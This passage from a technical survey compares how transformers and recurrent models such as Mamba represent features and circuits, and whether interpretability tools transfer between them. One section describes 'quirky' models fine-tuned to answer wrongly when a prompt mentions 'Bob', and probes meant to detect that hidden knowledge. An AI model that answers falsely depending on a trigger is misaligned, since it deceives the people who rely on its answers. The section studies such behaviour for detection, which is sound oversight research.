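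Gröger and colleagues reran the comparison on 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with size. Other global scores also lost their trend. The nearest-neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85, but a version of CKA that uses only distances between nearby points showed no alignment after calibration. So inputs that are close together in one model tend to be close together in another, but the distances between them differ. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

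Their formula for chance also helps interpret the score of 0.16. The expected overlap between unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above that, even if searching for the best layers accounts for a little of it. But on average, the two models share fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours.

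The loss of global similarity matters a lot for transfer because a probe or a steering vector is a direction in the whole space. Shared neighbourhoods probably aren't enough to transfer one between networks by rotation, so researchers would have to fit a new one, as they already do for each new transformer. Knowledge about which things a network groups together is more likely to transfer. However, the models in this reanalysis were all transformers, so it shows what happens when the type of data changes but provides little direct evidence about a change of architecture.

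Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbours match while distances don't. They write a network's vector for an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\bigl(Z(X) \odot M(X)\bigr) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes $X$ has, such as being an animal or being red. It depends only on the input, so it is the same for every network. $M(X)$ contains the network's weight for each attribute, $A$ contains the direction for each attribute, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\eta$ is noise. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, two inputs are close together when they share enough attributes, which is why neighbourhoods match. The exact distances also depend on the weights and directions, which differ between networks.

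The attributes should therefore match better than the raw vectors. Bangachev and colleagues extracted the attributes with SAEs and found that they often did. (Wang and colleagues had already found many matching SAE features in a transformer and a Mamba model.) Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if networks learn rare words from fewer examples. So findings about common concepts may be more likely to transfer.

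They are not convinced that chance explains the effect of width. Wider networks have more room to keep attribute directions at right angles, which would make their representations truly more alike, and the extracted directions did get closer to right angles as width increased. This may well explain part of the effect. But a real gain in similarity should remain after the shuffling test, and most of the trend in CKA didn't.

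### What it means to represent the same thing

Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't settle what two networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with the horse as an error, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, with no error. Similarity scores are based on correlations like this one, which are the same under both interpretations, so the scores can't show which is right.

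This can cause practical problems for interpretability. Researchers might find a direction in a transformer that responds to false statements. It might track falsehood, or it might track statements that people seldom write down. Even if they found a direction with exactly the same neighbours in a new architecture, they still wouldn't know which one it tracked. They could tell the difference only by testing it on common misconceptions or obscure truths.

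Landau and Keren look for a solution in theories that tie what a state represents to its function. On the classic versions, a state represents what it evolved to indicate, which would leave out language models. They prefer Nicholas Shea's account, in which a state can acquire its function through learning and feedback, and what it represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. To find out whether two networks represent the same thing, researchers would then have to study how later parts of each network use its states, as circuit analysis does.

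They mainly dispute the idea that convergence shows networks recovering the structure of reality. They think the evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They cite the Aristotelian reanalysis in support, but they describe it as a proof about chance correlations between activations and properties of the world, when it concerns chance similarity between two networks. The modest claim would be enough for transfer, as long as the structures are useful in the same way.

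### A worked example with numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Convergent Evolution*. They looked at the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, the vectors a model assigns to these tokens before its first layer runs.

Suppose we plot one entry of these vectors for each whole number from 0 to 999. If the curve alternates between high and low, it has period 2 and separates odd numbers from even ones. If it repeats every ten numbers, it depends on the last digit. Features like these are called periodic. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each period is present, and a strong period shows up as a spike.

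Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, recurrent models such as Falcon-Mamba, and word embeddings that predate the transformer. The same spikes appeared when they used no model and just counted how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people like round numbers. The shared spikes are therefore weaker evidence of universality than they first appear.

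They then checked whether the pattern was usable. They trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and fitted linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after dividing by 10 is simply the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

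Here $T$ is the number of possible remainders. Chance gives 0, and a perfect probe gives 100%.

| Source of the number vectors | Kappa for odd or even | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent model | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997 | chance | chance |
| The same LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Number frequencies only | chance | chance |

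A kappa of 85 means the probe got the last digit right about 87% of the time. The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, yet its probe did no better than guessing. A researcher who compared only the spikes would have wrongly concluded that the transformer finding held for the LSTM too, and any tool that relied on reading the last digit would have failed on the LSTM.

Fu and colleagues prove why this can happen. Sort the $N$ numbers into $T$ groups by remainder. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$, $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings, and $\Phi_T$ the total Fourier power at period $T$ and its harmonics. Then

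$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

The power measures how far apart the centres of the groups are. If it is zero, all the centres coincide and a linear probe cannot separate the groups. But a probe also needs the groups not to overlap, and the power does not measure how spread out each group is.

Their proof uses an embedding with a single entry:

$$x_n = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

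With $T = 10$, $A$ multiplies the last digit and $B$ multiplies the number without its last digit. If $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the number 7 is at 35, 17 is at 35.03 and 997 is just below 38, while the numbers ending in 8 start at 40. Each last digit has its own stretch of the line, so a probe can read it perfectly. If $B$ is raised to 50, the numbers line up in their ordinary order and the last digits cycle. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, and a long stretch contains every digit about equally often, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because it depends only on $A$.

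Real embeddings have many entries, so the direction of the spread matters too. Fu and colleagues describe it with a condition number, the ratio of a group's spread in its widest direction to its spread in its narrowest. When this number is high, even a large signal can separate the groups poorly if it lies along a direction where they are wide. The LSTM's condition number was 8,569, so for ten groups, their bounds allow the best possible separation to vary by a factor of about 77,000 for the same Fourier power. In practice, the LSTM's separation was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

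Making the LSTM shallower didn't help. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, cut the condition number to 1,048 and produced the partial recovery in the table. The remaining gap may come from other differences, such as the LSTM's fewer parameters and lack of normalization layers. Still, this suggests that whether a network is recurrent is a poor guide to what will transfer. Mamba models are also recurrent, but they already have a residual stream, and Mamba-2 did well on the same test.

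The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, mattered about as much as the choice between modern architectures. On the last digit, the transformer scored 85 with an optimizer called Muon but 72 with the more common AdamW. With AdamW, Mamba-2 did better than the transformer, scoring 80.

The data mattered even more. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the transformer kept its spikes but its probe's score fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated texts, the score fell from 85 to 29. So the spikes need only the frequencies, while the usable structure depends on which words and other numbers appear nearby. This fits the general argument well, because the networks that learned usable structure had to capture something real about how people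 use numbers.

A last set of experiments shows that learning the same representation depends heavily on the task having few good solutions. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the model had to split them into three-digit tokens and add each part modulo 1,000. Both optimizers then led to the same spikes and near-perfect probes. In base 15, the usable periods became 3, 5 and 15. But when every number and every sum fitted into a single token, the model didn't have to work with remainders. The learned representations then differed between optimizers, and even between two training runs of the same transformer with different random seeds.

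## Whether transformers and recurrent models share features and circuits

Number embeddings are only one small family of features. To find out how similar transformers and recurrent models are in general, researchers have to compare features of every kind without choosing them in advance. Wang and colleagues made the first careful attempt in October 2024, comparing the transformer Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model.

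The comparison uses two models with a lot in common, the recurrent model Mamba and the transformer Pythia. Both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split text into the same tokens, and their residual streams have the same width. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, because a Mamba layer has one part where a transformer layer has two.

### Matching features one by one

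Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They then ran the models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature fired at each token. For every Pythia feature $i$, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one with the most similar record:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

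Here $v$ is a list of a million strengths for one feature. The correlation is 1 if two features rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74.

That number means little without something to compare it with, because even identical models wouldn't score 1. Training an SAE involves random choices, so two SAEs trained on the same activations find somewhat different features. Training the language model involves random choices too. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same search in two cases where the architecture stayed the same:

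| Comparison | What differs | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on one Pythia model | The SAE's training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | The SAE's training, plus the model's random start and the order of its data | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | All of the above, plus the architecture | 0.74 |

The other two rows show that architecture accounts for little of the gap between 0.74 and 1, since switching to Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining Pythia.

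Individual features varied around the average. Wang and colleagues compared each feature's best match in Mamba with its best match in the second Pythia, and the difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features. For 90% of all features, it lay between −0.22 and 0.14, so a minority had a clearly worse match in Mamba. The test slightly favoured Mamba because its 24 layers provided twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12.

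The matches tended to occur at corresponding depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia, for example, usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba. In the reverse search, the first five layers of Mamba mostly matched the first two of Pythia, so simple features seem to take up a larger share of Mamba's layers. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent model, and got slightly lower scores, which they thought might be due to how the SAEs were trained.

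Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity, however, when they compared Pythia's feed-forward neurons with the closest equivalent in Mamba. Mamba has no real counterpart to these neurons, and because of superposition, two networks can have the same features without sharing any neurons. Even between transformers that differ only in their random initialization, earlier researchers found counterparts for just 1% to 5% of neurons. Comparing only neurons would wrongly suggest that Pythia and Mamba have almost nothing in common.

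### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from the ten passages where it fired most strongly. Features that fire on a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark, often had match scores close to 1. More complex features usually had match scores between 0.3 and 0.8. Features with match scores below about 0.2 mostly had no recognizable meaning, so they may be noise from training.

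Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because correlation depends on how strongly features fire as well as when. For example, if both models have a feature for return statements in code, but one fires most strongly in short functions and the other in long ones, their correlation could be well below 1 even though they share a theme. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the change in architecture isn't the main cause of the drop.

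Matches between simple features are rather weak evidence for universality. The residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token, so almost any model with a residual stream will contain a direction for "semicolon". More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, and most matches that close involve simple features like this one. A feature for deception would presumably be more complex, and complex features match less closely.

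Wang and colleagues also warn that SAEs recover only some of a model's features and may merge several real features into one. The features SAEs miss could differ more between architectures than the ones they recover. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

A smaller change of architecture gives a similar result. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary "dense" one. It uses a crosscoder, an SAE that learns a single dictionary for both models, so their features don't have to be matched afterwards. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in activations and found significantly fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. But nobody has yet checked whether these features are meaningful, and the paper recommends changing the method before using it on models this different.

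### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of the features in Mamba, a recurrent model from the state-space family, align with a transformer's. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between the two architectures. Both figures are less informative than they seem.

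Nagaraj and colleagues compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored how strongly a feature fired and recorded only whether it was on. They then measured overlap with the Jaccard score:

$$J = \frac{\text{tokens where both features are on}}{\text{tokens where at least one is on}}$$

For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, the highest score with any Pythia feature was between 0.23 and 0.41. Even the top score isn't very high, because if the two features fire equally often, each fires without the other about 42% of the times it fires.

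The figure of 99.98% depends on the threshold that Nagaraj and colleagues chose after seeing the range of scores. They counted a feature as aligned if its score was above 0.35, so a feature at 0.34 counts as divergent and one at 0.36 as strongly aligned. With a threshold of 0.5, no feature would have counted as aligned.

It is also unclear how high the scores would be by chance, because features that are active on many tokens will overlap by accident. If one Pythia feature were active on every token, its Jaccard score with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. If Mamba's features were each active on 35% to 41% of tokens, nearly all of them would then count as aligned, even if the two models had no concepts in common. This could also explain why the scores fall in a narrow band, while those of Wang and colleagues ranged from near zero to near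 one. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the features are active or include a baseline from random pairs, though they recommend such a baseline for future work. A shuffling test like the one Gröger and colleagues used would show whether the scores are higher than chance.

The three features that the study counted as not aligned may be its more useful contribution. One fires on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Another fires on slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in Spanish words, while its closest match in Pythia fires only on line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting. But they acknowledge that the mixing could have come solely from their Mamba dictionary being smaller than their Pythia dictionary, which had 32,768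 features.

A difference in training data could account for much of the mismatch behind the 5% figure. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba-130M, trained on the Pile, with a GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They didn't compare two models of the same architecture to find out how much the data mattered. Even two transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia, might not have matched, since Sun and Toneva's equivalence score between those families was only 0.13.

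Their features were also much coarser. Their SAE compressed each activation into 230 numbers, from which they built a dictionary of 512 features. Each of Wang and colleagues' SAEs had 24,576 features. They also don't define what makes a feature transferable in the passage where they report the 5%.

The same passage gives an activation similarity of 0.78 between the two models but a functional similarity of only 0.23. These scores have the same weaknesses, but they are a good reason to ask whether features that fire alike also function alike. Two features can fire on the same tokens and still have different effects on what the model does next. Wang and colleagues' correlations measure only when and how strongly features fire, so detecting such differences requires comparing circuits.

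### How Mamba performs induction

Wang and colleagues started with the best-known circuit, induction, which completes "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat". They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the changed activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. Their test sequences were random tokens, but the cat sentence shows what they found:

1. They patched the recurrent state of each layer just before the second "cat". Patching layer 17 lowered the score of "sat" by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had hardly any.
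2. They patched what goes into the state of layer 17, one position at a time. Only the position after "sat", which is "on", made a real difference, lowering the score by 9 to 17 points.
3. They patched what the convolution takes in at "on". Both "cat" and "sat" mattered.

When a text contains "cat sat on", Mamba's convolution combines "cat" with "sat" at the position of "on" and writes the pair into the state. When "cat" appears again, the model uses it to look up "sat". Wang and colleagues say a transformer implements the same algorithm because it also links the two words first and looks one up later, but the transformer links them at "sat", one position earlier.

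Researchers studying Mamba found that it writes information about a token into its state one token later, which they call the off-by-one motif. They also saw it in an early test on sentences about John and Mary, where the information about each name entered the state one token after the name. They don't know why Mamba does this, since in principle it could write the information without the delay.

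Because of the delay, a researcher who used the transformer circuit as a guide to Mamba could easily conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit. They would patch the input to the state at "sat", but doing so changed the score by about 0.01 at most.

The small Mamba models that Arora and colleagues trained on lists such as "A 2 C 3" show the same delay. In nine of the ten models that made real progress on the task, the convolution joined each key to its value one position after the value, at the next key.

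Arora and colleagues also tested how much Mamba depends on its convolution, which normally covers the current token and the three before it. When they removed the convolution or limited it to the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. Extending it to just one earlier token caused a sudden jump in performance.

They then tried a task where the key and value can be any distance apart, like reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and working out who ate the chicken. Mamba did not need the convolution for this task. It gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4% and used a two-layer version of induction, much like a transformer's. Another model, Based, learned the transformer's version on both tasks, even though it combines short convolutions with a kind of attention that takes less compute. How a model performs induction therefore depends on the task and the model's components,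 not only on whether it is a transformer.

### What the convolution makes harder

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, found a task that transformers learn easily but Mamba doesn't. Each sequence contained five different orderings of the same three numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37. At the end, one of the orderings appeared again in reverse, and the model had to locate the original.

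Mamba's convolution mixes tokens using a different weight for each position, so "28 92 37" and "37 92 28" become quite different vectors before they reach the recurrent part of the layer, which then has to match them. Attention receives the tokens unmixed and can compare them one at a time.

To check this explanation, Chen and colleagues added a connection that let the tokens and information about their positions bypass the convolution. Mamba then did much better, so the recurrent part could evidently do the matching once it received separate tokens.

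In another task, Chen and colleagues had Mamba combine two simple operations on a number, and it hardly used its recurrent state. The answers barely changed when they blocked the state from passing on the relevant tokens. They then copied the convolution's output from one sequence into another, and Mamba nearly always gave the answer for the sequence the output came from.

The convolution is a minor component compared with the recurrent state, but it seems to cause the clearest differences in these circuits. This makes "recurrent" a poor label for predicting which circuits will transfer. Arora and colleagues mention that designers have also put short convolutions into other architectures, so a transformer with one might show the off-by-one delay too.

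### Recall in larger models

Recurrent models fall furthest behind transformers on recall, or looking something up in earlier text, because their state has a fixed size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that both the state and the embeddings have to grow with the vocabulary. However, this difference in ability doesn't necessarily mean that the two kinds of model use different mechanisms.

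In models of seven and eight billion parameters, Bick and colleagues found that both Llama and Falcon-Mamba answer multiple-choice questions by gathering each option into a summary and then selecting among the summaries. They tested this by restricting the important heads, so that the gathering heads could read only within a single option and the selecting heads could read only the summaries. Llama, Falcon-Mamba and a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama all did as well on MMLU with these restrictions as without them.

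The recurrent models' selecting heads focus less sharply than the transformers', and this weakness can account for a large gap in ability. Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers separately, each to imitate one layer of Llama, then combined them into one model. It scored 64% on tests of knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. When they swapped Llama's original layers back in one at a time, most had little effect or did harm, but layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. A single attention head from that layer raised it to 44%.

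*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* describes an even larger effect. A recurrent model distilled from a transformer scored 13.2% on a dictionary lookup test, while one that kept the transformer's ten best retrieval heads scored 99%. A few components may therefore explain much of the difference in what the two architectures can recall, and the rest of their circuits may be fairly similar.

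Bick and colleagues found that Mamba gathers and selects information in separate layers, whereas Arora and colleagues found both steps of induction in a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to Arora and colleagues' use of shallow models and artificial tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' Mamba was trained on ordinary text and also linked and stored its pairs within one layer. The length of what the model has to gather may matter more. A convolution that covers four tokens can join "cat" to "sat", but many multiple-choice options are longer than four tokens, so the model may need a separate layer to gather them.

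### Who does the work in a hybrid

Researchers disagree about whether the recurrent layers in hybrid models take part in recall at all. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma and a larger hybrid, Jamba, on finding one particular sentence in a long irrelevant text. With all attention switched off during the answer, the models scored 0%, even when shown the text and question twice. Their scores were almost perfect with only about 15% of the attention heads left on.

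Other abilities depended less on attention. Without it, Jamba lost 6.6 points on GLUE, a test of basic language understanding, but about 42 points on MMLU. This is consistent with Bick and colleagues' view that MMLU largely tests lookup.

Michalak and Abreu's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Switching off attention shows that retrieval needs attention, but to show that attention is enough on its own, they would have had to disable the recurrent layers as well.

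Zeng and colleagues disabled the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Granite and found that lookup needs them in two places. The earliest ones preserve the identity of each token. This role seems fairly generic, because a linear function applied to each token separately could replace the whole first block without reducing accuracy on the lookup task. A later block, which they call the Address block, prepares the query that an attention layer uses to find the right entry.

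In these hybrids, the recurrent layers determine which entry to look for, and the attention layers find it. Without the Address block, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model could still answer because of its later layers, but the share of attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Smaller models had no such backup, and accuracy dropped to 13% in the smallest Qwen model tested and to zero in a one-billion-parameter Granite model.

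The most direct evidence of a shared circuit comes from a transplant between Qwen and Granite, which were trained by different companies and use different kinds of recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet in Qwen, Mamba-2 in Granite). Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's, without changing either model's weights, and got accuracies of 92% to 94%. This is stronger evidence than a high correlation between features, because the transplanted block had to work inside a different model.

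The experiment involved one simple lookup task, though, and both models are hybrids, so it doesn't show that a pure transformer forms its queries the same way. Earlier studies of retrieval in transformers provide little information about how the queries form.

The mechanism also varied with size across six Qwen3.5 models. In the larger ones, a chain of recurrent blocks, each guiding the next attention layer, does the work that a single Address block does in the smaller ones. A researcher who had found the decisive block in a smaller Qwen model would have to look for several in a larger one, even though the basic design is the same.

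## Whether tools built for transformers work on recurrent models

Because Mamba's features matched Pythia's so often, Nagaraj and colleagues expect circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering to carry over to Mamba with little loss. Similar features are only indirect evidence, since a tool may rely on parts of a transformer that Mamba doesn't have. Researchers have gathered better evidence by running the tools on recurrent models. Tools that only read or change the residual stream mostly worked as they were, but those that follow information from one token to another had to be rebuilt.

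### Steering

In April 2024, Paulo and colleagues tried three methods built for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, starting with steering. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and fine-tuned both for chat. For each behaviour and layer, they subtracted one average activation from another to get a steering vector, as in the slang example. They added this vector, multiplied by a number between −3 and 3, while the model answered questions about seven behaviours.

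The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These figures come from the best layer for each multiplier, and steering at a typical layer would have less effect. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal, so the method's weaknesses carried over as well. At seven billion parameters, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 to some vectors but more predictably, because in Llama 2 a larger multiplier didn't always produce a larger effect.

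Paulo and colleagues also invented a version for recurrent models, state steering, which applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state $s$:

$$v^{\text{state}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

Here $z$ is the behaviour, $\neg z$ its opposite, $\ell$ the layer and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many questions. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. A recurrent model carries a fixed-size state forward, so a single addition to that state can affect everything that follows. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and, just before the reply, added half of a vector made from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English". RWKV wrote the story in French. A transformer has no direct counterpart to this state, because its record of earlier tokens grows with the text.

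The stories are selected examples. On the multiple-choice questions, steering the state and the residual stream together usually had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because changes to the residual stream already affect the state. In February 2026, Mohan and colleagues wrote that interpretability had led to few practical improvements in state-space models, despite the many steering methods available for transformers.

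### The tuned lens and the "quirky" models

The second method was the tuned lens, which refines the logit lens. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector. Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

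These formulas don't involve attention. The lens needs only pre-norm residual blocks, in which each layer computes its output from a normalized copy of the stream and adds that output to the stream. The stream at any layer is therefore the final stream minus the updates from later layers, so it can reasonably be read as an unfinished prediction. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream after each addition, and Paulo and colleagues think it is unclear whether the lens suits that design. The lens may therefore work better on Mamba than on that original transformer.

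The tuned lens worked on both Mamba and RWKV. At every layer, it had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, the lens mostly returned the current token instead of a guess at the next one. This happened because Mamba's embeddings are tied, meaning it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. Early in the network, the residual stream is still close to the current token's vector, so it decodes to that token. RWKV, which is also recurrent, didn't have this problem, but a researcher who compared only Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, could easily have blamed recurrence.

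The third experiment used "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and wrongly when it mentions "Bob". Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to do this on eleven tasks. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

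Averaged over the tasks, six kinds of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. Scores varied a lot between tasks. In both models, nearly all the probes were almost perfect on the same one task and at chance on the same two others. A related detector, meant to flag Bob's questions as unusual, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

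These results are good news for anyone who hopes to check a future model for hidden knowledge. But all of these methods except state steering treat the layers as black boxes that add something to a vector, and Paulo and colleagues tested no circuit-based tools.

### Editing facts

Using ROME on Mamba meant choosing a new place to make the edits, and Sen Sharma and colleagues got the best results by editing a layer's output matrix. In a separate patching experiment, they restored the clean residual stream at the end of the subject's name while holding one component at its values from the corrupted run, to see how much of the recovery depended on that component. Blocking the output matrix reduced recovery the most. This is weak evidence on its own for editing there, because everything a Mamba layer computes leaves through the output matrix, so blocking it also blocks the other components.

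The edits are more convincing. Changes to the output matrix held up best when the researchers reworded the question, but they stopped working after about layer 43. In early layers, changes to the matrix that feeds the convolution generalized poorly to new wordings.

Another tool needed no new component. It replaces the model's computation from subject to answer with one linear function, estimated from five examples. For 10 of 26 kinds of fact, this function gave the right answer more than half the time in Mamba, compared with 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, it did badly when a question had many possible answers.

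Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that the two models are so alike because both process text from left to right. A model can't identify a subject until the end of its name, so retrieving facts about the subject becomes useful there. If they are right, future models that process text in this order should also retrieve facts at the end of the name, whatever their components.

### Reading and cutting links between tokens

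An attention head computes an explicit weight for each pair of positions, which researchers can plot or set to zero. Mamba computes no such weights. But Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that they are implicit in the recurrence. Writing out every step of the state update for one channel gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

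$C_i$ acts like a query and $B_j$ like a key. The product of the $A$s is the share of token $j$'s original weight that remains at position $i$. If each $A$ were 0.9, a token ten steps back would keep about 35% of its weight.

Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. There are also far too many to inspect. A small vision transformer has three heads per layer, while a comparable Mamba has 384 channels, each with a separate matrix for every number in its state. Ali and colleagues averaged over channels, which makes the maps readable but discards the kind of detail that led researchers to induction heads.

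Ali and colleagues tested the maps on image classifiers. The unprocessed maps picked out the object's pixels with 67.6% accuracy in Mamba and 59.7% in a transformer. With a more elaborate method adapted from transformers, the transformer scored higher, at 79.3% to Mamba's 74.7%. They warn against concluding that either model is easier to explain, but the maps are clearly of some use in both.

The hidden attention covers only the recurrent part of a layer, not the convolution before it or the gate after it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds both and extends the approach to other designs, including RWKV.

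The convolution also prevented Sen Sharma and colleagues from blocking the flow of information between a single pair of positions. When they subtracted token $j$'s contribution from the output at position $i$, Mamba could often still use information from the token, because the convolution had already copied some of that information into the next three positions.

A year later, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero anyway, over nine consecutive layers at a time. They tested 672 facts that all their models answered correctly. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject to the last token lowered the probability of the right answer, most of all when the cut was somewhat past the middle of the network. Leaks through the convolution would tend to hide this drop, so finding it is good evidence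 that the three models move information about the subject in a similar way.

The differences Endy and colleagues found are harder to interpret. GPT-2 depended on the words for the relation, such as "is owned by", in its early layers, while Mamba depended on them in later ones. But Mamba's convolution copies part of the subject into the words right after it, so cutting off those words may remove information about the subject too. In Mamba-1, stopping the last token from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. They don't explain this result. Removing useful information shouldn't make the right answer more likely, so the intervention probably has some side effect.

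They also introduced a tool that relies on recurrence. Each channel has a learned decay rate, so researchers can tell from the weights which channels lose information quickly. Cutting the subject's links only in the slowest third of channels did about as much damage as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third did almost none.

### Searching for a circuit

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a complete circuit in a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Each prompt introduced three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then described two of them giving someone a present and stopped just before the recipient's name. If Lauren and Isaac are the givers, the right answer is "Lucas".

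In a transformer, researchers would patch attention heads to find where information about the names moves. Mamba can move it through either the convolution or the recurrent state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked both routes in a layer by feeding its convolution the activations from a prompt with a different name. The state receives its input from the convolution, so it then held only information from that prompt. They did this to every layer, then restored one layer at a time, choosing whichever helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82% of them.

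Next, they swapped names inside layer 39 by subtracting the layer's average activation for the current name and adding its average for another. This switched the answer to the new name more than 95% of the time. They had to make the change one token after the name because of Mamba's off-by-one delay. The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions in a sentence but much less so for the two repeated names, so an earlier layer must already mark repetition.

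Automated circuit search needed less rebuilding. These tools treat a network as a graph in which each layer's output feeds every later layer. To test the connection from layer $i$ to layer $j$, they swap one term in the input to layer $j$:

$$\text{input}_j' = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

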